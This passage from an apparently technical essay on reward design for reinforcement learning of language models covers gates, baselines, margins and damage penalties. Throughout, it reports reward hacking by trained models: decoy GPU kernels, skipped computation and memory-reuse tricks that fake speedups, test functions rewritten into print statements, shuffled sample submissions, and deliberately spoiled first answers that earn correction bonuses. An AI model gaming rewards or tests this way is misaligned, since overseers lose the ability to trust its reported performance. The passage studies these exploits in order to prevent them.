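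A large margin may also discourage lazy answers, since no one can reach 1.2x by polishing a summation. But it can withhold reward from good kernels, which often start out barely faster than the reference. In one of Kevin's attempts, the first kernel ran at 1.06x. The second didn't compile, the third ran at 0.61x and the fourth at 1.19x. Two more revisions changed nothing, and the seventh reached 1.93x. A gate at 1.2x would have given that attempt no reward until its seventh turn.

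It therefore makes sense to base the margin on the noise, which a designer can estimate by timing the reference against itself many times. If σ is 2 per cent, a margin of 2σ puts the gate at 1.04x, and Kevin's first kernel clears it. Above the gate, the formula can then discourage small gains by giving them little reward.

### What a small gain earns

Liu, Huang and colleagues use a formula that pays very little just above the baseline. A program earns 0.4 if it compiles, another 1.0 if it is correct, and, if its speedup s is at least 1, a further

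0.375 × (log₂ s)², up to a maximum of 1.5.

The speed term is about 0.03 at 1.2x and 0.375 at 2x, and it reaches its maximum at 4x. Taken alone, it gives a policy almost no reason to stop at a small gain. But a correct program earns 1.4 even at 1.0x, and that changes which risks are worth taking.

Suppose a policy can either write a low-effort program that reliably runs at 1.05x or attempt a more ambitious one that runs at 2x if it works and earns no reward if it fails. The last column shows how often the ambitious attempt must succeed to match the low-effort program's average reward.

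| Reward for a correct program | 1.0x | 1.05x | 1.2x | 2x | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin: 0.3 + s | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.50 | 2.30 | 59% |
| Dr. Kernel, before the profiling term: 1 + s | 2.00 | 2.05 | 2.20 | 3.00 | 68% |
| AMDKernelVault | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.43 | 1.78 | 79% |
| Clipped improvement: s − 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 5% |
| AMDKernelVault's speed term alone | 0 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.5% |

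AMDKernelVault's speed term gives the least reward for small gains, but its complete formula favours caution more than the other two published rewards do. The fixed rewards for compiling and correctness, 1.4 in all, make the lazy program attractive because the policy risks losing them if it attempts anything harder. Removing both lowers the success rate a harder attempt needs from 79 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

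Baronio and colleagues saw something similar when they varied the weight on correctness. With a weight of 1, which Liu, Xu and colleagues later used, the model concentrated on correct kernels and explored faster ones less, and its reward levelled off and then fell. The reward also levelled off when they removed the weight. They settled on 0.3 because they thought the model still needed some credit for being correct.

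The AMD results are mixed. On a test of speeding up existing kernels, the trained model's output was correct for 84 of 100 kernels, but the best ten averaged only a 1.14x speedup. GPT-5's best ten averaged 1.32x, so larger speedups were possible. On TritonBench-G, another set of kernel-writing tasks, reinforcement learning raised the average speedup of correct programs from 1.19x to 1.46x, the highest of any model compared. So a large reward for correctness doesn't always limit speed gains, though there is no run without that reward to compare against.

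*DRTriton* (Guo, Lin and Yang, 2026) separates correctness from speed. Its training method makes all correct answers to a problem more probable, and the speed reward only determines how the credit is divided among them. Each correct answer gets a weight proportional to exp(speed reward / 0.1). If the speed reward is the logarithm of the speedup s, the weight is proportional to s¹⁰, so a kernel at 2x gets 1,024 times the weight of one at 1x. Because the weights add up to 1, an answer that is the only correct one gets all the credit whatever its speed, as it would in GRPO.

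They compared five speed rewards using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and problems with a single operation.

| Speed reward | Correct | Correct and faster than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| log s | 42.3% | 18.6% |
| s^0.25 | 38.1% | 14.4% |
| s^0.5 | 30.9% | 5.2% |
| s^0.75 | 30.9% | 2.1% |
| s | 32.0% | 3.1% |

Rewarding speed more steeply did not reliably produce faster kernels. If the ablation used the main experiment's setting of 0.1, the reward in the last row gives a 2x kernel about 22,000 times the weight of a 1x kernel, yet hardly any of that model's kernels beat PyTorch. Steepness alone doesn't explain the ranking, because s^0.75 rewards a doubling of speed almost the same as the logarithm does, yet it did worst. Guo and colleagues report one result per formula and no spread, so the small differences may be chance, though the drop from 18.6 to 3.1 per cent is less likely to be.

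### Refusing trivial answers directly

Many designers prefer to detect and reject trivial answers rather than adjust thresholds. Baronio and colleagues' bans work this way, as does the penalty for unchanged programs in *ThetaEvolve*. The verifier in *MusaCoder* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats forbidden PyTorch calls as a separate category of failure, alongside compilation errors and wrong results.

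A ban doesn't depend on timing, so a copy can't get past it by luck. It also keeps the reward for slow but correct kernels. After training, Kevin produced a correct kernel in 46 per cent of attempts, but one at least as fast as the reference in only 15 per cent. A gate at 1.0x would have withheld reward from about two thirds of the correct kernels, many of them legitimate.

Bans on particular words are easy to get around, though. AutoTriton's training gave zero reward to programs without the marker that declares a Triton kernel. The model learned to include a marked kernel that the program never called. About 10 per cent of the released model's programs on KernelBench's single-operation tasks still cheated, by Liu, Xu and colleagues' count. A word ban can also penalize legitimate programs. If Kevin's check is a plain text search, a program with a comment about a "second pass" over the data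 would get no reward.

Checking what a program does is more reliable. Liu, Xu and colleagues record which Triton kernels run and mark a program as incorrect if none do. During training with this check, the 14B model's rate of cheating on Level 2 fell from about 20 to 3 per cent. Guo and colleagues replace each kernel with one that does nothing, to verify that the program uses its kernels. This should also expose a program that runs a decoy kernel and throws away the result.

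Neither check catches a lazy program, because its one trivial kernel runs and affects the result. The table applies three rules literally to four programs with made-up speeds.

| Program | Kevin's ban on PyTorch operators | Do-nothing test | Gate at 1.2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the reference, 1.0x | refused | refused | no reward |
| Own kernel for a trivial step, rest in PyTorch, 1.0x | refused | accepted | no reward |
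| Convolution in PyTorch, everything else fused, 1.5x | refused | accepted | rewarded |
| Everything in its own kernels, 0.8x | accepted | accepted | no reward |

It is hard to say whether a ban should reject the third program. Liu, Xu and colleagues' example of good fusion spends 86 per cent of its GPU time in the model's own kernels but still leaves a convolution to PyTorch. That was sensible, because PyTorch's convolutions rely on a heavily tuned library that a small model can hardly match. Kevin's rule would give the program zero, which is right if the aim is to teach a model to write every kernel itself but wrong if the aim is fast code.

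The two methods work well together because they fail on different programs. A behavioural check removes copies whatever their measured speed, so the margin no longer has to exclude those that measure faster by chance. The gate denies credit to programs that do a little real work but gain almost no speed, which are hard to describe with a list of forbidden words.

### Fast for the wrong reason

Both methods can miss a program that cheats and scores far above the baseline. KernelBench's original test ran the reference immediately before the model's kernel, and the kernel could receive the same memory for its output. That memory still held the reference's correct answer, so a kernel that computed only part of the output passed the correctness check. Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the model's kernel first.

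A kernel that does a tenth of the work might appear ten times as fast. Under the clipped improvement, it would earn a reward of 9, while a legitimate kernel with a 1.2x speedup earns 0.2. Raising the margin makes the problem worse, because it removes the reward for modest legitimate gains but still rewards the exploit. A cap, such as Liu, Xu and colleagues' limit of 3 on the speedup, reduces the exploit's reward, but the exploit still earns the maximum.

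Liu, Xu and colleagues found a program that inflated its measured speed by skipping the real computation in training mode, which was the default. When they trained without their check for cheating, genuine progress stopped after about 50 steps. Cheng and colleagues list other tricks, such as changing the benchmark's settings and using asynchronous execution, with which the timer can stop before the work is finished.

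A designer can look for implausible scores. Liu, Xu and colleagues note that current models rarely achieve genuine speedups above 3x, so a reported 10x warrants a second test with different code. But a kernel that skips a third of its work may score 1.5x, the same as a good kernel that does all of it. No speedup threshold can separate the two, so the designer has to fix the test.

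## Whether the baseline can be trusted

For GPU code, the designer gets the baseline by timing the reference program, but for most other tasks the designer has to decide which answer takes no skill. If another answer that takes no skill scores higher than the chosen one, the gate rewards it as progress.

### Effortless answers the designer missed

τ-bench is a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent looks things up in the database of a simulated airline or shop and changes the records when a request calls for it. Some requests are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the database as it was. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returns only empty responses passes 38 per cent of the airline tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o passed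 35 per cent.

An agent that outputs the whole database also takes no effort, and it scores higher than one that does nothing. A few tasks only check whether the reply contains certain text from the database, so this agent passes them as well as the tasks that doing nothing passes. In total, it passes 40 per cent of the airline tasks. On the retail tasks, doing nothing passes 6 per cent, and outputting the database would pass up to 9.6 per cent, because another 3.6 per cent only check for text.

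The baseline b has to be the trivial policy's score on each task, rather than its average across tasks. On the airline tasks, doing nothing scores 1 on the impossible requests and 0 on the rest, which averages 0.38. If a designer sets b = 0.38 for all of them, the gate has no effect, because every score is either 0 or 1, and the clipped improvement turns a 1 into (1 − 0.38) / 0.62 = 1 and leaves a 0 at 0. An agent that does nothing still averages 0.38.

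The designer also has to use the best score from several trivial policies as the baseline for each task, because different tasks have different easy answers. Suppose table A is the earlier table with ten bad cells. Table B has 100 cells, of which 70 are corrupted and 60 should be zero. Copying scores 0.90 on A and 0.30 on B. Writing zero in every cell scores 0.05 on A and 0.60 on B. The last two columns show the clipped improvement for a policy that copies A and fills B with zeros.

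| Baseline | b for A | b for B | Reward on A | Reward on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of copying | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Score of copying on each table | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Better of the two trivial policies on each table | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The extra measurements are cheap, since each trivial policy needs only one run per task. (If the scorer is noisy, taking the highest of several scores sets the baseline slightly too high, which works like a small margin.)

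Even a long list can leave something out. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited one of their own benchmarks. The agent's task is to download trade records page by page, remove duplicates and submit the result with a description and a log. The original scorer graded the form of the submission and never compared the records with the true ones.

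| Submission | Original score | Clipped improvement with b = 0.648 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty file, tidy description and log | 0.648 | 0 |
| Invented records, consistent description | 0.987 | 0.96 |
| Correct records, consistent description | 0.987 | 0.96 |
| Correct records, contradictory description | about 0.59 | 0 |

If the designer considers only the empty file, the baseline is 0.648 and invented records earn as much reward as correct ones. Adding invented records to the list of trivial answers raises the baseline b to 0.987, and then even a correct submission earns nothing. No baseline can help when an effortless answer scores as high as a correct one, but with the longer list the designer can find the problem before training. Zhang and colleagues replaced the scorer with one that checks the records themselves and gives invented records 0 and correct ones 1.

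Part of a score can also come from the software around the model. In the benchmark's original set-up, the software retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. On the benchmark's leaderboard, a script with fixed rules and no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, against 97.5 for agents using Kimi and Claude. The trivial policies should therefore run inside the same software as the trained one, so that the baseline includes the software's contribution. A baseline from a different set-up may be very inaccurate. On τ-bench, Zhang and colleagues found that switching between its four standard set-ups changed the same model's reward by up to 0.267.

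### Tasks on which nothing should change

Setting the baseline separately for each task removes the reward for doing nothing on τ-bench, but it also removes the reward for a correct refusal. On an impossible request, b is 1, so an agent that reads the fare rules and declines to change the ticket earns 0. An agent that never reads the rules and one that wrongly changes the ticket also earn 0, so the task gives GRPO no training signal. The other airline tasks all require the agent to do something, so a policy trained this way may learn to grant requests it should refuse.

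When a query-rewriting model copies the original query, it can be hard to tell whether it is exploiting the reward or making the right choice. Wang and colleagues treated this copying as reward hacking, although the search engine already did well with the original queries. They subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward for any output identical to the query. They also wrote a prompt that encouraged alternatives, whereas earlier work had told the model to keep the query if it found nothing better.

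On HotpotQA, the trained rewriters scored between 0.6894 and 0.6955, against 0.6633 for the original queries, so better queries did exist. DeepRetrieval, an earlier method that Wang and colleagues reproduced for comparison, scored 0.6681 on HotpotQA. On NFCorpus, a collection of medical texts, DeepRetrieval scored 0.3676, against 0.3677 for the original queries. A policy that mostly copied the original queries would get about the same results as DeepRetrieval.

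Rewriting queries can worsen the results of a stronger search engine. Killingback and Zamani (2025), in *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks*, tested nine search models on eight sets of complex queries, such as half-remembered film plots and patients' medical histories. Gemma-3 27B, a language model much larger than any of the search models, rewrote the queries in three ways: by answering the question, by writing a document that would answer it, or by reasoning at length and including the reasoning in the new query. All three techniques lowered both the quality of the top ten results and the share of relevant documents found in the first thousand for the best search model, GTE Qwen 7B, but they often improved the results of weaker models.

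These figures are averages, so rewriting may have helped on some queries. Gemma also had no training for this task. GTE Qwen 7B scored 0.346 out of 1 on the original queries, so better queries could still raise the score a lot. But a policy that could do no better than these three techniques would serve its users best by leaving most queries unchanged.

A gate would train the model to rewrite queries even when rewriting makes results worse on average. Suppose the original query scores 0.35, and a rewrite raises that to 0.45 one time in five and lowers it to 0.25 otherwise. Rewriting then lowers the average score to 0.29, but its average reward under the clipped improvement is about 0.03, while copying the original query earns 0. Unlike a programmer with a test suite, someone using a search engine can't check the result and reject a bad rewrite.

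One remedy is to drop tasks where the trivial answer is hard to beat. Wang and colleagues left two of their four datasets, FEVER and SciFact, out of reinforcement learning, partly because the original queries already scored highly. Dropping such tasks avoids rewarding needless changes, but it also gives the policy no training in leaving good inputs unchanged. A repair policy trained only on corrupted tables, for example, may damage a clean one. Filtering out tasks with high baselines would also miss the query in the example above, because its baseline is only 0.35.

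The designer can instead keep these tasks and reward the policy for correctly leaving them alone. The size of this reward matters. Suppose one table in five is clean, any edit damages a clean table, and the policy can't yet tell which tables are clean. If returning a clean table untouched earns 1, always copying averages

0.2 × 1 = 0.20,

while always attempting a repair averages

0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16,

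because four tables in five need repair and one attempt in five succeeds. Copying is the better policy again. If the reward for restraint is 0.5, copying averages 0.10 and attempting wins. In general, with a share k of clean tables, a reward a for leaving them alone and a success rate q, attempting wins when

a × k < q × (1 − k).

A low reward causes a problem later, when the policy has learned to recognise clean tables but is sometimes unsure. It then gets more reward on average by editing, unless it thinks the probability that the table is clean is above q / (q + a). With a = 0.5 and a success rate q that has risen to 0.8, this threshold is 62 per cent, so the policy will edit many tables that are probably clean.

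The designer must also know which tasks call for no change. That is easy for tables that the designer corrupted on purpose. For a search query, the designer can show only that none of the rewrites tried so far did better. On τ-bench, the scorer could require the agent to name the rule that forbids the request. An empty response would then fail, so the baseline would drop to 0 and the gate would reward a correct refusal. But the list of trivial policies would also need one that refuses every request and cites the most common rule.

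Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, reward a decision of this kind, except that the model decides whether to keep its own answer. The model answers a question, writes a criticism that argues for another answer, judges whether the criticism's answer is right, and then gives a final answer. It earns 1 for a right final answer and 0.4 for a correct judgment. It loses 0.5 if it abandons a right answer, or if it ends up wrong after rejecting a criticism that was right.

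Abbasloo and Cheng then tested Qwen3-8B on 327 questions against 17 critics, nearly all of them other models. The figures are percentages of correct final answers.

| | Model right at first, critic wrong | Model wrong at first, critic right | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.3 | 84.1 | 63.5 |
| After training | 88.9 | 53.3 | 75.8 |

The model became much better at keeping correct answers but worse at accepting valid criticism, even though the reward penalises both kinds of mistake equally. A repair policy that learns to avoid unnecessary edits may likewise leave more corrupted tables unrepaired.

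### Baselines that the policy can lower

Some training methods measure improvement from the model's own first answer, which lets the policy influence its baseline. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, used a reward of this kind in SCoRe, a method for teaching a model to correct its own mistakes. The model answers a problem, reads an instruction that its solution might contain an error, and answers again. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model tends to give its best answer first and then repeat it. To prevent this, SCoRe adds a bonus to the reward for the second answer:

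α × (r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong. Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1. Abbasloo and Cheng, who trained two other models with SCoRe for comparison, used 10. Each answer also earns its ordinary reward, so the total with α = 10 is r₁ + r₂ + 10 × (r₂ − r₁).

| First answer | Second answer | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 |
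| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −9 |

A model that knows the answer gets a total reward of 2 if it answers correctly both times, and 11 if it answers incorrectly first and then correctly. Deliberately getting the first answer wrong yields more reward on average even if the model then recovers only one time in five, since 0.2 × 11 = 2.2. The same incentive exists for any α above 1, because a higher r₁ then lowers the total.

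The bonus looks like potential-based shaping, with α times the latest answer's score as the potential, but shaping would also add α × r₁ when the model gives its first answer. That would cancel the −α × r₁ in the bonus. The model would then gain nothing by spoiling its first answer, but the reward would also no longer favour correcting a mistake over being right at once, which was the purpose of the bonus.

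SCoRe's results show little sign of spoiled first answers. On MATH, training raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's first-answer accuracy from 52.6 to 60.0 per cent, both with and without the bonus. The bonus raised second-answer accuracy from 62.6 to 64.4 per cent. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, training Gemini 1.0 Pro with SCoRe lowered first-answer accuracy from 53.7 to 52.4 per cent, a difference of two problems. SCoRe's first training stage may have helped, because it rewards only the second answer and strongly penalises any drift in the first. The model therefore enters the second stage with first answers much like those it gave before training.

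Abbasloo and Cheng's runs of SCoRe are harder to interpret. On Qwen3-8B, SCoRe's first answers were about as accurate as those from the other training methods. On Gemma-2 9B, 32.9 per cent of them were right over nine benchmarks, compared with 36.9 to 37.1 per cent for the other methods. About 5 per cent of SCoRe's first answers on Gemma were badly formatted during training, compared with less than 2 per cent for every other method. A badly formatted first answer scores zero, which makes the bonus easier to earn. However, the accuracy gap could exist without the model exploiting the bonus, because accuracy varied by 3.7 points between runs and half of SCoRe's training held the first answers close to those of the untrained model, which was right only 27.0 per cent of the time.

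Abbasloo and Cheng observed the exploit in their own codebase, but they don't describe the run in which it happened. They explain that rewarding a model for correcting a flawed first answer encourages it to make that answer worse so that there is always something to correct. Their published reward doubles the points for a right final answer, from 1 to 2, when both the first answer and the criticism were wrong. A model that spoils its first answer and recovers in this way gets those 2 points plus 0.4 for a correct ruling, or 2.4 in total. A model that is right throughout gets 1 for its first answer, 1 for its final answer and 0.4 for its ruling, which is also 2.4. Without the point for a right first answer, a model could score more by spoiling that answer, so the exploit probably arose under different weights.

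They ran three checks on the final method. The first, which measured first-answer accuracy, is the most direct test for spoiled answers. Accuracy rose from 53.3 to 55.6 per cent on Qwen3-8B and from 27.0 to 36.9 per cent on Gemma-2 9B. Any of the training methods raises it, so a comparison with models trained only to answer correctly is more informative. Those models reached 54.1 and 37.0 per cent, and a model that often spoiled its first answers should have scored clearly lower than that.

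The second check measured how often the final answer repeated the critic's. The rate was 0.693 when the exchange took place but only the first answer earned a reward. It was between 0.393 and 0.419 in the versions that rewarded a correct ruling, and 0.705 in a version without the ruling. The gain therefore doesn't come from adopting the critic's answer more often. The third check found badly formatted answers in fewer than 2 per cent of cases, apart from SCoRe's first answers on Gemma. As Abbasloo and Cheng point out, a model that rejected good criticism would pass all three checks.

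### Fixed baselines go out of date

A designer can remove the incentive to spoil first answers by fixing the baseline before training. In SCoRe, this would mean collecting first answers from the untrained model, scoring them once and using those scores as r₁ in the bonus, so that nothing the policy writes could lower its baseline. Mehrab and colleagues similarly used an outside model's score to limit how far their model could lower its own baseline.

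The untouched table is a fixed baseline that never goes out of date, because copying it scores 0.90 however good the policy becomes. A baseline that reflects a model's ability does go out of date. Suppose the untrained model's first repairs score 0.92 and the designer fixes b there. Once the trained policy's first repairs score 0.96, it can hand in the same repair twice and earn

(0.96 − 0.92) / 0.08 = 0.50

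for a second attempt that changed nothing.

As the model trains, stored first answers also stop resembling the mistakes it makes. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a model on wrong answers collected beforehand, each paired with a right one. It then repaired 59.8 per cent of a fixed set of faulty programs written by another model, up from 47.3 per cent before fine-tuning and close to SCoRe's 60.6 per cent. But when it revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1 per cent on the first attempt to 54.3 per cent on the second. This model imitated examples instead of learning from a reward, so reinforcement learning with a fixed baseline might do better. Kumar and colleagues also found that adding stored first answers to SCoRe's training could help, especially when data was scarce.

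A compromise is to recompute the baseline periodically with a frozen copy of the current policy, although the threshold then rises during training. The policy still can't gain by deliberately giving bad answers to lower the baseline, as long as training gives no credit to the answers that set it.

Abbasloo and Cheng handle their critic in much this way. A critic that suits the model at the start of training may be too weak later, so they use the current model as its own critic. They never train on the text of the criticisms, so no reward encourages the model to write weak ones. But the critic and the answering model share weights, so the criticisms could still get worse as a side effect. To rule this out, they tested the trained model against critics that training had not changed. With the untrained Qwen3-8B as the critic, the trained model's final answers were right 73.2 per cent of the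 time, compared with 60.5 per cent for the untrained model. A designer who updates a baseline during training can run a similar test by also measuring progress against the original baseline scores.

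## What is lost below the threshold

Even with a well-chosen baseline, a gate gives the same reward to every answer that fails to beat it. The policy can't learn from the differences between these answers, and it gets no extra penalty for those that do damage.

### Groups in which nothing clears the gate

A GRPO group in which no answer clears the gate provides no learning signal. If each answer independently has probability q of clearing the gate, this happens to a group of size G with probability (1 − q)^G.

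| Chance that one answer clears the gate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 3% | about 0% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |

*ThinkPrior* (2026) calls a group silent when all its answers get the same reward. It shows that, with pass-or-fail rewards, the squared advantages in any other group add up to the same total, whether one answer is right or half of them are. A low success rate therefore reduces the number of useful groups more than the strength of the training signal from each one, so the paper selects training prompts by their chance of producing both right and wrong answers.

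On hard tasks, most groups can be silent. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that before training, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters earned no reward on 45.6 per cent of problems in MATH and 82.9 per cent in DAPO-MATH, a harder collection. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the shares were 41.7 and 79.2 per cent. One pass of GRPO through the data lowered these shares by only 1.7 to 5.7 percentage points. Silent groups can also do harm, because many training set-ups penalise the model for drifting from its starting point, and in a silent group only that penalty acts on the model. Agrawal and colleagues warn that it can make the model unlearn what it knew about hard problems.

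Their remedy is to take the advantages from a process reward model's step scores when every answer in a group is wrong. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, only correctness counts. They report that average accuracy rose by about 20 per cent for the smaller model and 12 per cent for the larger one.

A designer who applied this idea to the table would need a fallback score that gives no credit for copying, such as the share of bad cells that the policy fixed. If the fallback were the raw score, one failed repair in a group with seven copies would again get an advantage of −2.65, which is the problem the gate was meant to solve.

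### Training that starts from zero reward

Larger groups don't help if no answer ever clears the gate. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied this case with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The prompt lists the connections in a star-shaped graph, in which ten branches of ten nodes each run out from a centre. The model has to give the path from the centre to a named end point, and it earns a reward only if the whole path is right. The researchers tried four methods:

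- Dr. GRPO, which is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation
- VinePPO, which credits each reasoning step with the change in the chance of success, estimated from the model's own continuations as in Singh and colleagues' experiments
- progress rewards, which do the same but let a different model, the prover, write the continuations
- best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, which rewards the model for getting at least one of N answers right, to encourage variety

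All four methods stayed at zero. The methods themselves worked, since each solved a smaller graph, with three branches of three nodes, on which the untrained model already succeeded about 20 per cent of the time.

VinePPO fails because it credits each step with the change in the estimated chance of success. When no continuation reaches the end point, that estimate is 0 before and after every step, so no step earns credit. Any step score derived from a gated reward has the same weakness. A stronger prover could avoid this in principle. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two, which solved the large graph about 65 and 85 per cent of the time. The provers gave non-zero credit on roughly half the steps or a little more, but the trained model still solved nothing, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters. The researchers suspect that the provers were too unlike the model they were supposed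 to guide.

Changing the training data did work. When half the training problems were graphs with five branches of five nodes, plain Dr. GRPO learned to solve the large graph as well. With easier graphs than these, the model solved only the easy half of the data. When the easy graphs had only two branches, it often tried just two branches before answering, and when their branches had two nodes, it learned to look the answer up in the list of connections. Training on a mixture of all four kinds of graph succeeded, so a designer doesn't have to know in advance which difficulty is right.

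The study covers one artificial task and one model, and none of its four methods included the relevant remedy of giving credit for a partly correct path.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested partial credit in *RL Grokking Recipe*. Their puzzles ask for a program, in an invented language, that accepts or rejects strips of coloured tape. Qwen3-4B, the model they trained, never produced a fully correct program, even with 128 attempts. Training that rewarded only fully correct programs brought no improvement. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. Progress may have stopped because the model settled on programs that pass many tests without solving the puzzle, since even a program that accepts every tape passes some, or because the remaining tests were hard.

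Using the two rewards in sequence worked. The researchers warmed up the model by rewarding the share of tests passed, then switched to rewarding only complete success. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps and then jumped to nearly 100 per cent. Each step used 768 sampled programs, so even a success rate of half a per cent gave the model about four correct programs per step to learn from. A long flat stretch in training is therefore weak evidence that a gate is too strict.

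A designer could likewise train on the raw partial score first and add the gate once some answers clear it. On the table, however, the raw score favours copying from the start of training, so this warm-up would teach the model to copy. The warm-up needs the same kind of score as the fallback, one that gives no credit for copying.

### A correctness gate on a search agent

Verma describes a gate that solved one problem but would have caused another on a harder task. He trained a four-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching. Rewarding only correct answers left the agent behind a smaller published one, so he later tried a reward that added up five parts: the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one (F1, between 0 and 1), a bonus for answers supported by the retrieved text, and penalties for many searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. By step 1,000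 the training score was about 0.50, but the share of held-out questions the agent answered exactly had fallen from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. The agent had learned to earn points for good search habits, which was easier than earning them for correct answers.

He then made those points depend on correctness:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (bonus − penalties),

where σ is the logistic function. The factor F1 × σ(F1) is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. This is an outcome gate that opens gradually instead of at a threshold, so an answer that is nearly right still gets some credit for its habits. Verma reports that the hacking stopped. In a later comparison, a run without the gate survived but performed worse, so he credits the gate with improving what the agent learned and not with preventing collapse.

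The gate worked because F1 was above zero on a meaningful fraction of answers. Verma warns that on a task where nearly every answer has an F1 of zero, the gate would withhold everything and training would again have no reward to learn from. For such tasks he recommends a supervised warm-up, partial credit or easier problems before adding the gate.

The formula also drops the penalties when an answer is wrong, so an agent that answers wrongly earns 0 whether it searches once or forty times.

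### Charging for damage

In the table example, the same gap means the gate can reward a reckless policy more than a careful one if the reckless policy makes slightly more complete repairs. Policy A repairs the table completely 20 per cent of the time and otherwise returns a table that scores 0.85. Policy B repairs it completely 21 per cent of the time and otherwise returns a table with no correct cells. The clipped improvement averages 0.20 for A and 0.21 for B. Training therefore favours B, although for every 100 tables it completely repairs only one more than A and leaves 79 with no correct cells.

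A designer can correct this by charging λ for each unit of score lost below the baseline:

reward = max(0, s − b) / (1 − b) − λ × max(0, b − s).

A failed repair loses 0.05 under policy A and 0.90 under policy B, so the average rewards are

A: 0.20 − 0.80 × 0.05 × λ = 0.20 − 0.04λ

B: 0.21 − 0.79 × 0.90 × λ = 0.21 − 0.711λ

and copying still earns 0. A beats B when λ is above 0.01 / 0.671, or about 0.015, and it beats copying when λ is below 0.20 / 0.04 = 5.

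| λ | Policy A | Policy B | Copying | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0 | B |
| 0.1 | 0.196 | 0.139 | 0 | A |
| 1 | 0.16 | −0.50 | 0 | A |
| 5 | 0 | −3.35 | 0 | A and copying tie |
| 10 | −0.20 | −6.90 | 0 | copying |

With λ = 10, losing a cell below the baseline lowers the reward by as much as gaining one above the baseline raises it, because 1 / (1 − 0.90) is also 10. The reward is then 10 × (s − b), the plain difference on a larger scale, so the argument for clipping applies again.

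The range from 0.015 to 5 is wide enough that a rough choice of λ will do. One way to choose is to ask how many complete repairs would make up for a destroyed table. With λ = 1, destroying a table costs 0.90, so one repair slightly more than makes up for it. But the upper limit depends on the policy's skill. If an attempt succeeds with probability q and a failure loses d on average, attempting beats copying when

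λ < q / ((1 − q) × d).

With d = 0.05 and a success rate of 2 per cent, the limit is about 0.4 instead of 5. A designer training a weak policy should therefore start with a small λ and raise it as the policy improves.

Standard GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels λ when nothing in the group clears the gate. However small λ is, it then penalises a lone failed repair among seven copies as heavily as it rewards a successful one, just as it does under the raw score, and the limits calculated above no longer apply.

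Not dividing by the standard deviation avoids this, and so does setting a minimum value for it. With λ = 1 and a minimum of 0.1, the failed repair's advantage shrinks to −0.44 and the successful one's stays at +2.65. Another option is to penalize only the part of a loss above 0.05. Policy A then receives no penalty for its failures, and policy B is still penalized for 0.85 of the 0.90 it loses. However, ordinary failures again produce no signal, and a policy can break a net five cells without penalty.

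### When legitimate reward is scarce

A strict gate can also make other exploits more attractive, because it reduces the reward for honest work, which competes with them. Wu and Tang (2026) examined this competition in *From Rebound to Remedy* by training two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on LeetCode programming problems. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. The models could also rewrite the function that runs the tests, although no prompt suggested doing so.

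In roughly the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests but gained little, because the new tests contained checks that their own programs failed. They then returned to solving the problems, with a low success rate on medium and hard ones. After about 25 steps they began rewriting the tests again, this time replacing the checks with print statements that can't fail, and this behaviour became dominant. The pattern appeared in all five runs of each model.

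Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to cheating because honest solutions earned too little reward. To test this, they first replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems honestly, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still went back to cheating. They also limited how many correct programs could influence each training step, trying caps of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10. Both models returned to rewriting the tests sooner when the cap was lower.

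The cap is the more informative test because it changes how much reward honest work can earn without changing the problems. A gate strict enough to exclude useful partial work reduces that reward in a similar way. For example, a policy might complete 2 per cent of tables, return a half repair 30 per cent of the time and find a way to read the answer key in 1 per cent of attempts. Under the clipped improvement, honest work earns 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.17 on average and cheating earns 0.01. If the designer adds a margin of 0.05, the half repairs earn nothing, so honest work earns only twice as much as cheating instead of 17 times as much.

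A gate set exactly at the trivial baseline takes away less, because answers that improve on the input keep all their credit. The experiment also made cheating unusually easy, and a designer who can lock the test files should do that first. But *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes something similar happening without any such permission, in work on training a model to write machine-learning programs for data-science competitions. On difficult tasks, the reward of some early, mostly smaller models levelled off at a very low value. The researchers found that these models were exploiting the reward, for instance by shuffling the task's sample submission and handing it in. They added a judge model that checks each program before it runs and gives −0.5 to any it considers a hack.

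### Easier tasks and supervised warm-up

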